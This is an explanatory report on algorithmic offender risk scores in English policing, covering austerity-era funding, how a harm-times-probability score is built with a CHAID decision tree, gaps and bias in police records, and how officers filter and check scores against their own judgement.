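# Algorithmic risk scores in UK policing under budget cuts, and how officers use them in decisions

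## What are police risk scores, and why did budget cuts encourage their use?

A police risk score is a number or band that software calculates from police records to rank people by expected future offending, victimisation or harm. Several forces in England use these scores to help supervisors choose whom to deal with first, because there are far more known offenders than the officers on duty can visit. In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) reports interviews from 2018 with seven officers from an unnamed, mid-sized English force. One was an offender manager, an officer who monitors and supports a set list of offenders in the community, who said the team could not "keep an eye on everyone arrested for burglary or robbery all the time".

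The ranking is often based on two other numbers, a harm score and a probability. The harm score measures only past offending and weights each recorded offence by seriousness, so a murder counts for more than a burglary. The probability comes from a predictive model, a statistical program that uses past cases to estimate how likely a future event is. In the force that Marciniak studied, the software multiplies the two numbers, so a persistent offender with a fairly minor record can rank close to someone who offends rarely but seriously.

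Avon and Somerset Police, the force for Bristol and the surrounding area, rejects part of this description. On its public web page *Data science*, the force denies that any of its models calculates how likely a person is to commit a crime, and describes the score as an aid to professional judgement. But the page lists decision trees and regression among the force's methods, and both normally estimate how often people with similar records went on to offend. The denial makes most sense as a warning that officers should not read a score of 80 as an 80% chance of offending.

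An invented example shows how a score's mistakes are measured. Suppose a force has 1,000 known offenders on file, and 100 of them will offend again within a year. The software flags 80 people as high risk, and 40 of them offend. The 40 who are flagged but do not offend are false positives, and the 60 who offend without being flagged are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged people who offend, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of people who offend that the software flagged, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Now suppose the team has time for only 20 visits and asks for the top 20 names. Precision may well improve, but staffing now limits recall to 20% however good the software is, because the list has room for only 20 of the 100 people who will offend.

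A risk score applies to a named person and can affect how officers treat that person wherever they are. It differs from a place-based forecast, which identifies the streets or small areas where crime is likely and so helps a force direct its patrols.

### Who uses the scores, and in how many forces

In Marciniak's force, detectives and the unit that assigns tasks used the scores to decide which investigations and arrests came first. A manager gave the example of a person wanted for shoplifting, which would not normally be urgent. The force moved the person up the list as "a really nasty individual". Offender managers and neighbourhood officers used the same ranking to choose people for help with housing or addiction, or for court orders restricting what they could do. Senior officers referred to the ranking in regular tasking meetings, where supervisors decide which people and problems get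 officers' time. These uses were part of a wider change. The force had adopted a threat-harm-risk approach, which ranks work by likely harm instead of type of crime, and had dissolved the teams that specialised in particular crimes.

*The ‘golden view’*, a survey of scoring in British public services by Dencik, Redden and colleagues (2019), notes that Durham's police force built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to sort people into risk categories. The tool informed decisions by custody officers, who are responsible for people under arrest at a police station. Avon and Somerset gave its app to beat officers and intelligence staff. According to the trade site UKAuthority, the screens showed a person's offences in a table and on a map, the trend in the harm they had caused, gaps in the intelligence, and whether they were wanted by the police. The force designed the app to hold data on around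 300,000 people, according to Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (2026).

Estimates of how many forces use these tools vary. In 2019 the human rights organisation Liberty used 90 freedom of information requests to identify 14 forces with some kind of predictive programme. On Liberty's list, as reproduced by Dencik and colleagues, only Avon and Somerset, Durham and West Midlands assess individuals. The latest count comes from Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism*. According to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*, Amnesty found that at least 33 forces across the UK have used prediction or profiling tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals.

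The difference between three and eleven is not evidence of growth, because Amnesty counted all forces that "have used" such tools, including any that have since stopped, and it counted profiling as well as prediction. The counts also depend on how prediction about individuals is defined. Marciniak includes London's Gangs Violence Matrix, a police database of suspected gang members, in this category, while Liberty lists the Metropolitan Police as using only mapping.

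### Police money and officers, 2010 to 2026

The 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales get money from both central government and council tax. In most areas, an elected police and crime commissioner receives this money and passes most of it on to the force. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments cut central funding by 30% in real terms between 2010–11 and 2018–19, according to *Financial sustainability of police forces in England and Wales 2018* (2018) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Commissioners' funding including council tax fell by 19%. Most of the cut in central funding came early, as the National Audit Office's previous report, *Financial sustainability of police forces in England and Wales*, had already found a 25% fall in 2015–16.

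Total cuts to police forces' funding ranged from 11% to 25%. Ministers reduced every force's grant by the same percentage, so forces that raised little of their funding locally lost the most. In 2018–19, Surrey raised 57% of its funding locally, while Northumbria raised 19%.

Forces responded mainly by reducing their workforces. As the table shows, officer numbers fell every year from 2010 to 2018 and then recovered. The officer figures for 2010 and 2018 are from the National Audit Office, as reported in East Devon Watch's *Only 9% of crimes result in charges after funding cut* (2018). The total workforce figures for those years come from Police Professional's *'Ineffective and detached' police funding criticised*, and the 2026 figures come from the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026).

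| | March 2010 | March 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 143,734 | 122,404 | 145,886 |
| Total paid workforce | 244,497 | 199,752 | 234,441 |

England and Wales now have slightly more officers than before the cuts, though fewer than at the peak of 147,745 in March 2024. Forces have about 12% fewer civilian staff and community support officers combined than in 2010. In March 2026, 29.4% of officers had less than five years' service, up from 14.4% ten years earlier. This could plausibly make a ranked list more useful, since new officers know fewer local offenders by name, but the workforce figures are not enough to establish this.

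Police funding began to recover before staffing did. The Home Office's *Police funding for England and Wales 2015 to 2026* (2025) shows that overall funding fell in real terms until 2014–15. By 2025–26 it was up to 19.8% above its 2015–16 level and up to 4.1% above its 2010–11 level. The comparison with 2010–11 is rough because the structure of police funding changed in 2015–16. The series covers counter-terrorism and national programmes as well as local forces, which helps to explain how it could be rising while the National Audit Office still found commissioners 19% worse off in 2018–19. The latest settlement, set out in UK Parliament's *Final Police Funding Settlement (England and Wales) 2026-27* (2026), provides up to £21.0 billion for policing overall, a real increase of 4.4%. Territorial forces get up to £18.4 billion of that, a real increase of 2.3%. Ministers also replaced the national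 target for officer headcount with one for neighbourhood policing.

### The reasons forces gave

Avon and Somerset's reasons are the best documented. In August 2016 a procurement manager, Jenkins (2016), requested £671,688 in *Recommendation to Award Qlik Sense Contract* to license Qlik Sense for 3,000 officers and staff. Qlik Sense is a commercial program that draws charts and dashboards from several databases at once. Jenkins estimated savings of £785,484 a year, which would recover the price of the licences in under a year. But the estimate mixed "cashable" savings, which a force can take out of its budget, with "non-cashable" ones, which usually means time freed for other work. It also covered far more than risk scores. Qlik Sense is a display tool, and the force built its predictive models itself and describes only a minority of its Qlik applications as predictive. Jenkins's opening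 argument was that staff could not work interactively with the force's "many unconnected datasets", rather than that the licences would save money.

The force's managers repeatedly linked the programme to the cuts. In *Visual analytics transforms efficiency*, a report on the software by Jacques (2017), Sean Price, the force's head of performance, spoke of "a position of increasing demand and reduction of resources". After interviewing Price, UKAuthority wrote that the need to stay effective despite budget cuts had prompted the programme. Price added that the savings were difficult to quantify, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate to the nearest pound. A developer who worked on the system told Dencik and colleagues that such tools were "a strategic imperative" for any organisation facing cuts. In *The Tipping Point*, Avon and Somerset Police reported 655 fewer officers and £65 million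 of savings since 2010, with another £17 million to find by 2021–22. The document argued for better funding, so the force had good reason to emphasise the losses.

A manager at Gloucestershire Constabulary also cited "police budgets across the country under pressure" in Data Centre Solutions' *Gloucestershire Constabulary protects local communities with real time insights from SAS*, although that system tracked hotspots and county-wide trends and did not score individuals. Marciniak concludes that the scores he studied were "born out of the need to prioritise work given budget cuts". His interviewees were enthusiastic users whom a manager of the system had introduced to him. Their accounts are good evidence of what the scores were for, but weaker evidence of why the force's leaders first wanted them.

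Price also referred to rising demand, which is harder to check. Police Professional reported that crime fell by 36% between 2011 and 2018, as measured by the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks the public about their experience of crime. Over the same period, victims more often reported crimes such as sexual offences, which are rarer and cost more to investigate, so demand could rise while crime fell. The National Audit Office found no common standard for measuring demand, and so no national picture of what forces needed.

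### Other explanations

Police were interested in repeat offenders long before the cuts. Marciniak traces this interest through labels from the "habitual offender" to the "usual suspects", and through research since the 1970s on the small group of people who commit a large share of crime. Intelligence-led policing, in which forces direct officers by analysing information about offenders and crime patterns instead of waiting for calls, shifted attention from how often such people offend to how much harm they do. Police also had analytical software years before austerity. Greater Manchester Police adopted statistical and intelligence-analysis programs after the Oldham riots of 2001 and used predictive methods on violent and sexual crime, according to The Register (2012).

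Avon and Somerset Police also had a record of failing victims. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that the force generally managed high-risk domestic abuse cases well but was inconsistent with medium- and standard-risk ones. Wilding and Burgess write that in 2014 the force faced shrinking budgets, the suspension of its chief constable, and an official report on its failure to follow procedures protecting some domestic abuse victims. After that report, the head of performance said, "We believe predictive analytics is the solution." The force had also mishandled complaints from Bijan Ebrahimi, a disabled refugee, for years before his murder in 2013. In BBC News' *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief*, Andy Marsh, a later chief constable, said the apps should help to prevent a repeat of that case, and spoke of doing the best he could with the resources he had. Nesta,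 an innovation charity, described the force's related data hub as a way to find and protect vulnerable people early.

These motives place different demands on a scoring system. A force that is short of officers wants a brief list with few false positives, because each one wastes a visit. For a force worried about overlooking victims, false negatives matter more, and it has to accept a longer list and more work. A manager can sincerely hold both aims, as Price and Marsh seem to have done, but one threshold cannot serve both equally well.

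Software companies also promoted these tools to police forces. The Register's 2012 article shows IBM presenting Greater Manchester as a model for other British forces. Price's remark about demand and resources, the clearest statement of the force's motive, also appeared in Qlik publicity carried by Bdaily (2017), so it served as advertising too. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later rated Avon and Somerset outstanding for its understanding of demand and cited Qlik Sense as part of the reason.

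Timing and stated motives do not prove that the cuts caused forces to adopt risk scores. A better test would compare forces that lost a lot with forces that lost little, and the rough comparison available does not suggest that deeper cuts led to more scoring. Every force lost money, yet Liberty found only three scoring individuals. Full Fact's *What's happened to police budgets?* shows the deepest cut in Northumbria (23%) and the smallest in Surrey (12%), and neither force is on Liberty's list. Two forces are thin evidence, and Liberty may have missed some programmes, but austerity was plainly not enough by itself. More likely, the cuts gave managers who already wanted such tools an argument their finance departments would accept. Interest in the tools has outlasted the shortage of money. The 2026–27 settlement, which raises funding in real terms, includes £119 million for police reform,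 part of it for a new national centre for AI in policing.

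## How is an offender's score calculated?

The software in Marciniak's force has scored offenders since 2016, and it covers every suspect and convicted offender in the force's database. The calculation is short:

score = probability of reoffending × harm score

According to Marciniak, the probability depends only on offences from the past two years, while the harm score adds up the harm from offences across the person's whole criminal career. Both count only offences that ended in a conviction or are still awaiting a court's decision. Officers see the total score, its two parts and a recency score, which is the share of the harm score that comes from recent offences.

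### The probability of reoffending

The probability comes from a decision tree, a series of branching questions that sorts people into groups with similar records. The force's developers built the tree with CHAID (chi-square automatic interaction detection), a method from 1980. According to StatSoft's *General CHAID Introductory Overview*, it has been especially popular with market researchers, who use it to segment customers. The developers trained the tree on two years of data from a group of prolific offenders. For each type of offence, the tree uses the time since the last offence, the number of offences and the average gap between them.

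An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose the data cover 900 prolific offenders, of whom 360 (40%) reoffended. The program first divides each numerical input into bands with roughly equal numbers of people. For time since the last offence, that might give three bands of 300:

| Time since last offence | People | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| 1 to 6 months | 300 | 93 (31%) |
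| Over 6 months | 300 | 87 (29%) |

The program then checks whether neighbouring bands really differ, using a chi-square test. This test compares the observed numbers with those expected if the bands made no difference:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

For the two lower bands, χ² is about 0.3, below the usual threshold of 3.84 for a comparison of this size. The program therefore merges them into one band of 600 people, 180 of whom reoffended. It then compares this band with the people who offended in the past month. If timing made no difference, 40% of each group would reoffend, or 240 and 120 people. Instead, 180 people reoffended in each group, which gives a χ² of 75, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

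The program does the same for every other input. According to IBM's *CHAID node*, it then splits the tree on the input with the smallest p-value, the one whose link with reoffending is hardest to explain by chance. It repeats this within each branch until no input passes the test. Everyone in the same final group normally gets that group's reoffending rate as their probability. If the example tree stopped after one split, a person who offended a fortnight ago would get 0.6 and one who offended a year ago would get 0.3.

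A single decision tree is fairly easy to explain, unlike the random forest behind Durham's HART, which combines many trees. But the force in Marciniak's study trained its tree on prolific offenders and applies it to everyone on file. Prolific offenders reoffend more often than most people with a police record, so the tree may overestimate the probability of reoffending for someone with one recent offence, though it could still rank people in roughly the right order.

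### A worked example

The example below uses Marciniak's harm weights for murder (100) and burglary (40). The weight of 1 for shoplifting and all the probabilities are illustrative assumptions.

| Record | Harm score | Probability | Score | Recency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old murder conviction, nothing since | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0% |
| Old murder conviction, new shoplifting offence | 101 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1% |
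| New shoplifting offence only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Four recent burglaries | 160 | 0.5 | 80 | 100% |

The shoplifting offence adds 45.5 points to the score of the person with the murder conviction. The theft itself accounts for 0.5 points, the same as it would for someone with no record. The other 45 come from the murder, which was worth 5 points before the theft and 50 after it. A minor new offence therefore raises the points for all the offences already on a person's record.

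There is a reasonable case for this, since police may well want to know that a convicted murderer has started breaking the law again, and a list that ranked people only by their latest offence would miss it. But the formula only resembles a forecast of harm. A true forecast would multiply the probability of each kind of offence the person might commit by its harm, then add up the results. The force instead multiplies the chance of any reoffending by all the harm on the person's record. In the example, the 0.5 may be mostly the chance of more shoplifting, but the formula multiplies it by the harm of the murder.

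A model can forecast a particular type of offence. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) lists separate models for violent reoffending by adults and by children, alongside a general reoffending model. According to Wilding and Burgess, the force told John Pegram, a police accountability campaigner in Bristol, that he had no risk score because it had not linked him to an offence in the past two years. Under that cut-off, the person with the old murder conviction would have no score until the theft.

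The recency score helps to correct for how long old offences keep counting in the formula. The person with the murder conviction and the burglar both have high totals, but the first person's record is almost entirely old (a recency score of 1%) and the burglar's is entirely new (100%). The total does not include recency, so an officer has to look at the extra column to see this difference.

A career total also tends to favour the young, who have had less time to build one up. Suppose two people, aged 20 and 50, each have a harm score of 160. The younger person has caused the same harm in two years of adulthood as the older one has in 32. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, the criminologists who designed the best-known British harm index, advise dividing each person's total by the time since they turned 18 (*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, 2016). Marciniak describes no such adjustment in the force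 he studied. He also notes that the score includes spent sentences, which people no longer have to disclose for most purposes, and calls for public debate about this.

### Who decides how much each crime counts?

The Cambridge index weights each crime by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point for a first-time offender. A murder counts for 5,475 days, or 15 years. Rape counts for 1,825, robbery for 365, burglary of a home for 20 and shoplifting for 2. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the time it would take to earn that amount on the minimum wage. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, around 700 offences have a weight.

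Sherman and colleagues chose starting points over actual sentences because actual sentences also reflect the offender's past and any guilty plea, neither of which changes the harm the crime did. They also wanted weights with some democratic authority. Parliament gave the job of writing the guidelines to the Sentencing Council, a body of judges and other experts, so neither academics nor police officers set the weights. Sherman and colleagues name budget cuts as one reason for the renewed interest in measuring harm, and they designed the index so that a force could adopt it without new money.

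The force in Marciniak's study uses different weights, which he says give violent crime more priority over property crime than the Cambridge index does. But under the two weights he reports, a murder counts for only as much as two and a half house burglaries, compared with about 274 in the Cambridge index. The adjustment may instead have favoured less serious violence, since the Cambridge index gives a common assault only 1 day, far below a burglary.

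The choice of weights can reverse the ranking. With the force's weights, the burglar in the worked example scores 80 and the person with the murder conviction and the new theft scores 50.5. With Cambridge weights and the same probabilities, the burglar scores 40 and the other person about 2,740. Even without the theft, that person would score 274 because of the old murder. A list built on Cambridge weights would probably consist largely of people who had once committed a very serious crime, whatever they were doing now. The force's flatter scale lets more persistent burglars onto the list. That may suit a force that wants to reduce its workload, but it is a policy decision that the Sentencing Council did not make.

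### Do a few people cause most of the harm?

The case for ranking offenders by harm depends on a small share of them causing most of it. In *Targeting the Most Harmful Offenders for an English Police Agency*, Liggins (2019) applied the Cambridge weights to 39,545 offenders whom Northamptonshire Police identified between 2010 and 2016. About 7% of them accounted for 80% of the harm that the force could attribute to a known offender. The paper calls this group the "felonious few", and Marciniak's force hoped to find and deal with such offenders earlier.

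The concentration of harm is less useful for prediction than it sounds. More than 95% of each year's high-harm group was new. Of the 610 people in the 2010 group, only 3.4% were in it again in 2011. Some of the others must have been in prison, but Liggins had no prison records to show how many. About a third of the group had only one offence in the seven years of data, so a score based on past offences would have given little or no warning of them. Because so much recorded crime had no identified offender, the group accounted for only 31.7% of all recorded harm.

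The Northamptonshire data support the probability half of the force's formula better than the harm half. After a first offence, 37% of people committed a second. After twelve, the chance of another was above 88%, and the gaps between offences became shorter. The number and spacing of offences are therefore sensible inputs for the probability. Average harm, though, fell from 74 days for a first offence to 36 for a twelfth. A harm score that never falls is highest for people with long records, even though their typical offence is becoming less serious. However, a small group kept committing serious crimes throughout the seven years.

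### What is missing from the records?

A score can only reflect crimes that somebody reported and police linked to a suspect. In an analysis of violence-related crime data from Avon and Somerset, only 58% of crimes had any information about the offender. Marciniak adds that the software underestimates the risk from people who offended in another force's area, because it lacks those records. It also gives no warning of someone with no history who moves quickly to serious violence.

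Scores can also rise because of information that should not count. A chief inspector told Marciniak about a woman whose score rose after she was one of more than 20 people arrested in a murder inquiry. Police never charged her, and under the force's rules an arrest without a charge should not have counted. An offender manager pointed out that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness, so the cause may have been a data-entry mistake.

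The developers limited the inputs to offences and prioritised serious crime to reduce the effect of bias in police records. Officers similarly argued that the crimes behind high harm scores are usually reported by victims rather than found by police. That is fair for murder and burglary. Sherman and colleagues exclude drug arrests and similar detections from their index because these partly measure how hard police are looking.

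But this argument is stronger for the harm score than for the probability. In the worked example, the new offence could be possession of cannabis, found in a stop and search. If the model counts that offence, the probability would rise in the same way and multiply the same old harm. Someone with an identical past whom police never stopped would stay at 5. Requiring a conviction or a pending case excludes many weak suspicions, but the data still omit offences that police never found.

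According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), developers often describe British tools that leave out race as objective because two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same prediction. This is fair only if the same behaviour leads to the same record. In the United States, a federal probation tool gave Black people higher scores on average. A study attributed 66% of the difference to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the study's assumption that criminal history does not stand in for race.

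Marciniak did not test whether Avon and Somerset's scores were biased. The force has compared average scores for white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas, an auditing firm that reviewed the force's data for Wilding and Burgess, replied that this comparison does not test for discriminatory outcomes. Two groups can have the same average score even if the software wrongly flags far more people in one of them.

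### Poverty in the data

Other systems draw on much more than offences. In *Pred-Pol-Pov*, Pearson, Bjerg Jensen and Adey (2024) mapped the data flowing into Avon and Somerset's Qlik Sense platform. They identified 61 applications, partly from computer screens shown in promotional videos, and searched public documents for evidence of data sharing. Their map links at least 195 applications, databases and organisations. One of the best connected is Think Family, a Bristol database that includes rent arrears, out-of-work benefits, free school meals, mental health concerns and support for addiction.

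Pearson and colleagues argue that many of these entries are proxies for poverty. A family that can pay for private addiction treatment and never falls behind on the rent is much less likely to appear in the data than a poorer one, and any extra attention poorer families get creates more records about them. Fraud and corporate crime hardly feature in the system.

The map is better evidence of who shares data than of how anyone's score is calculated. For many links, Pearson and colleagues could not tell what data was shared or in which direction, and they had no information about the weights. They do not show that free school meals raised a particular offender's score. Their clearest example is the area's Violence Reduction Unit, which brings together police and other public services. About half of the data for its victimisation scores came from council-linked databases, and they write that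 the unit also used this data in offender scores.

The developers in the force Marciniak studied avoided most of this problem. Rent arrears cannot raise a score there, and an officer can trace a high score back to particular offences. Poverty may still raise scores indirectly, because police record street crime and shoplifting more readily than fraud.

Leaving out social data can also make a model worse. In Bristol, a model for finding children at risk of sexual exploitation combined police and council data. When police extended it across the whole force area, they could not get data from the other councils, so they rebuilt it using police data alone. Wilding and Burgess report that staff then complained that vulnerable children were missing from the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. Nobody seems to have measured how the two versions compare.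 The model was also designed to find victims, who may have no police record, so its failure is weak evidence about models that rank known offenders.

For known offenders, better use of existing records may matter more than new sources. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) studied 274,811 people for the Ministry of Justice. It found no evidence that local police data significantly improved predictions of serious violence, although such data was available for only 8.7% of the group. New ways of summarising criminal history looked promising. A force that scores people on offences alone could try this without collecting new data, for instance by giving less weight to a burglary from 20 years ago than to one from last month.

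## How do officers combine a score with their own judgement?

In the force that Marciniak studied, a high score usually prompts a closer look. Officers cut the list down to the people they are responsible for and look up the names they do not recognise. They then weigh the results against problems the software does not measure, and take on as many people as they have time for. Marciniak calls this the co-construction of risk, because the software's output and the officer's filtering, checking and weighing together produce the judgement of who is risky. His evidence is seven conversations, so the findings depend on who he spoke to.

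### Who Marciniak interviewed

The most senior interviewees were a detective chief inspector and a chief inspector who covered neighbourhood policing. The others were a neighbourhood sergeant, two offender managers, a tasking coordinator and the business intelligence manager coordinating the software's adoption. Six were men, all were between 40 and 65, and all had substantial experience in their jobs. Marciniak chose the force because contacts in several UK forces had described it as one of the more advanced.

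The interviews were loosely guided conversations of about an hour each, in which Marciniak asked how data fed into decisions and fitted with professional experience. Interviewees also demonstrated an anonymised version of the software, so he could see what it allowed an officer to do. He did not sit in on tasking meetings or watch officers making decisions, and he recommends that later researchers do both, to learn more than how officers see themselves.

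The business intelligence manager supplied the names from a list of "power users", who had either adopted the software early and given feedback to its developers or ranked high on automatic measures of use. Marciniak accepts that they were probably keener than their colleagues, but argues that they also had more experience of the software and could describe rare problems. That is a fair defence of a study meant to find out what can happen, and he does not present the seven as typical.

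The way the force picked Marciniak's interviewees may still matter more than he allows. Someone who opens the case files behind a score probably registers as a heavier user than someone who only glances at the ranking. If so, the list over-represented officers who check the files, and Marciniak would have heard about plenty of checking even if most officers in the force did very little.

### What co-construction means

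There are two simpler ways to describe how officers use a ranked list. In the first, the software in effect makes the decision, because officers just work down the names. Critics of predictive policing have long feared this, since officers who do not understand a score would repeat any bias in the data. In the second, the officer decides and treats the score as one more piece of information, like a tip from a colleague. Forces tend to prefer this description. Avon and Somerset, for example, calls its score an aid to professional judgement.

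Marciniak thinks both leave something out. An officer who picks a name from a list makes a real choice, but the ranking determined which names were near the top, and the officer's own filter determined which list they saw. Changing either the software or the officer would change which people are picked.

He takes this way of thinking from actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats both people and objects as parts of the networks that shape what happens. Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, gives the example of a lecture. The overhead projector amplifies what the lecturer says and gives the students little chance to answer back, which helps make one person a lecturer and the others an audience. The students could still ignore the projector or take it over. Law objects to theories that assume in advance that machines drive people or that people drive machines.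 He thinks we have to examine each case to find out which matters more.

Mareile Kaufmann had already applied the idea to policing in a 2018 chapter on the co-construction of crime predictions. For a second chapter, *Who connects the dots?* (2019), she examined seven prediction programs and interviewed 11 developers, programmers, police staff and other experts. She had planned to write mainly about the influence of algorithms, but found that she could not describe it without also describing the people around them. People make much of their contribution before there is any prediction. Officers choose what to record, and the form limits what they can enter. One police interviewee estimated that about 20% of staff entered 80% of the information in the database. The same person described a rule that staff must explain in writing why they found something suspicious, because the data alone did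 not show it.

Kaufmann follows a prediction from the first data entry onwards, while Marciniak concentrates on what happens after the score reaches an officer's screen. By then, officers in the force he studied can do little to change it beyond correcting mistakes in the record. He contrasts his interviewees, who have to work around the score, with probation staff in earlier research, who adjusted the inputs until the score matched their own view of the offender.

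Co-construction is a weak explanation because it is hard to think of a case it would not fit. Strictly speaking, an officer who filters the list by area and then accepts every name has helped to construct the result, and so has one who reads every file and rejects half of them. Marciniak also makes a narrower claim that can be tested, which is that officers keep their discretion because they scrutinise the scores and weigh them against other things. The evidence for it comes from four activities that his interviewees described.

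### Filtering the list

The software ranks everyone in the force's database, so most officers start by limiting the list to their own area. The chief inspector also filtered it by release from custody, to see who might soon cause problems in the neighbourhood. The business intelligence manager mentioned filtering by type of offence, or by age for a team that works with children. One offender manager suggested sorting the list by the recency score instead of the total, to find people whose offending was escalating.

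That last choice can change the results greatly. In the invented records used earlier to explain the formula, the person whose only offence is a new shoplifting comes far behind both the burglar and the convicted murderer who has just committed a theft. By recency, the shoplifter ties for first place with the burglar, and the murderer drops below both. Neither order is wrong, because each is useful for a different question, and the officer chooses which question to ask.

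Filtering is also the activity colleagues are least likely to notice. Supervisors at a tasking meeting can ask why a name is on the list, but they have no particular reason to ask about someone a filter removed before the meeting. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found something similar in the Los Angeles police. In a talk summary published by Umeå University, she argues that data-intensive policing moves discretion to earlier and less visible parts of the process rather than eliminating it. She studied a much larger department with different tools, so her research supports the general point but cannot confirm what happened in the English force.

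### Checking a name against the case files

Once officers have a list that suits them, they look at the people at the top. They already know many of these people, and in those cases the score only confirms what they thought. When a name is new, the officer opens the case files, which are on the same platform, and tries to work out what raised the score.

Officers can check a score against their files without knowing much about statistics. Marciniak's interviewees knew only in general terms how the software produced the scores, although the platform included a spreadsheet explaining the probability of reoffending. They trusted a score when the files showed offences recent and serious enough to make it plausible. This check works because the software uses few inputs and an officer can recognise them in a record. Marciniak warns that other programs will be harder to follow, and an officer using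 one might find nothing in the files to compare with the score.

His main example of a successful check is the woman whose score rose after police arrested her in a murder inquiry but did not charge her. She had appeared on a "most wanted list", and the chief inspector knew of no reason for her to be there. After reading the records, the team took her off the list.

Her arrest should not have counted under Marciniak's description of the software, and he does not comment on the discrepancy. Someone may have ticked a box by mistake, or recorded a pending case and not updated it when the inquiry moved on. The software may also have counted more than its developers had told Marciniak, or the chief inspector may have been wrong about why the score had gone up.

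If a clerk ticked the wrong box, the error affected only one woman, but if the software was counting arrests, it may have raised the scores of more than 20 people arrested in the inquiry. Officers would have noticed only those whose scores rose enough to put them on a list. The chief inspector mentioned only the list, and taking a name off it does not correct the underlying record. Marciniak says that correcting the database has become a new task for all officers, because an error that would once have sat unused in a paper file can now change a score.

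*Data-driven policing* (Marciniak, 2021), a doctoral thesis that combines the English interviews with fieldwork in a large American police department, describes more generally how computer systems display inaccurate information and officers improvise workarounds. Removing a name by hand without correcting the record would be one such workaround. It solves the problem for one meeting, but the same name can come up again at the next.

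Checking a score can also lead officers to do more. The chief inspector described a domestic incident between two brothers, reported by a worried neighbour. Officers attended, saw nothing exceptional and dealt with it. The platform then gave the incident a very high score, and a colleague looked into why. The younger man, who had made the threat, had a history that suggested to the chief inspector that he really might stab his brother with a knife. The force put much stronger safeguards in place.

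That history was already in police files, so the officers who attended could have found it, though the chief inspector thought it understandable that they had not. Marciniak therefore leaves open whether the software gave the force a new ability or replaced the attention officers could give when the force employed more people. The case also cannot show that the score was right. If the younger brother never attacked anyone, the safeguards may have worked, or he might not have attacked anyone even without them.

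The chief inspector said the incident had come up "somehow, randomly", and "someone had the common sense to look at why". That sounds more like an alert colleague's initiative than a standard procedure. Both of the article's detailed accounts of checks, about the woman and about the brothers, come from this one officer.

### Problems that the scores do not cover

The neighbourhood sergeant worked in a town or city centre where the public worried about street disorder. Many of the people involved used drugs and repeatedly committed minor offences. They did not score highly, because the formula gives minor offences little weight, but the sergeant treated them as being as important as the high-risk offenders on the list. The sergeant said that good beat managers and community support officers could explain "why the data doesn't collect it" as well as say that the data was wrong.

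This is a disagreement about aims. The software may be ranking these people correctly by expected harm, but the sergeant is also responsible for whether residents feel that the centre is under control. Better data would not settle the disagreement, because the force would still have to decide how much weight to give each aim. Even so, the sergeant felt a need to explain why these cases were missing from the scores. Marciniak takes this as a sign that the scores had become the standard against which officers had to justify other choices.

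Other cases are missing because the records contain nothing to count. The detective chief inspector compared a person with no previous offences to an empty bucket, because it is hard to see a high risk coming from their record. The example was a woman who began to receive things through the post. She then received death threats, had animals left for her to find, and was eventually stabbed. The danger was not clear on the platform because the case moved quickly and there was no earlier offence.

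Marciniak concludes that officers keep track of cases that stand out to them from experience, whatever the scores show. That may well be true, but the stabbing is poor evidence for it. The detective was explaining what the software had missed, and nothing in the passage Marciniak quotes suggests that anyone had used professional judgement to recognise the danger in time. Knowing about a gap in the software helps only if somebody can fill it. A sergeant who walks the same streets every week can do that for street disorder, but it is much harder for a stalking case that reaches the police as separate reports, perhaps to different people.

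### More names than officers can take on

Even if the scores are accurate and officers have checked them all, there are still too many people to work with. The chief inspector was trying to manage "maybe the top one or two", but expected a couple of new names at every tasking meeting, a week or two apart, and working with one person took three to six months. If two new people arrived each fortnight, the team would soon be working with about 13 at once if each needed three months, or about 26 if each needed six.

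When new names appeared before the team had finished its current work, it could drop people halfway through, add to a list that was already too long, or ignore the new names until it had finished. The force had no policy for this. The chief inspector said the choice depended on "gut instinct" and a sense of what colleagues were already committed to. Marciniak calls the resulting list arbitrary because it depends on how many people the team can handle and when each name appeared.

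Officers also judge when help might work. The neighbourhood sergeant described seeing a rough sleeper trying to fill in housing forms in the doorway where he slept, and took this as a sign that the man might now accept support. This is probably the article's clearest example of an officer having useful information that a calculation based on past offences cannot include.

The chief inspector's method of taking the top one or two names is harder to classify. It depends on judgement, since no rule required it, but an officer who never questioned a score would choose the same people. Someone who saw only the team's choices could not tell a careful officer with no time from one who simply followed the ranking. In a well-staffed team the difference would be visible, because the careful officer would sometimes skip the first name and take the ninth.

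### Which mistakes get through?

The interviewees' accounts suggest that the chance of anyone noticing a wrong score depends mainly on whether the score is too high or too low, and on whether the officer already knows the person.

| | Officer knows the person | Officer does not know the person |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | Seems to confirm what the officer thought, so there is little reason to check | Officer opens the case files and may find the mistake |
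| Score too low | Officer may remember the person and raise the case anyway | Nobody has a reason to look |

The safeguard that Marciniak describes in most detail covers the top right-hand box, which is for strangers with surprisingly high scores, like the woman in the murder inquiry. If she had been a well-known local offender, officers might have taken the same false entry as one more reason to visit her.

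Agreement between an officer and a score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two are not independent. Officers mostly know people because the police have dealt with them often, and those dealings also produce the records behind the score. If police have stopped one young man far more often than his neighbours, he may be familiar to officers and have a high score for that reason alone.

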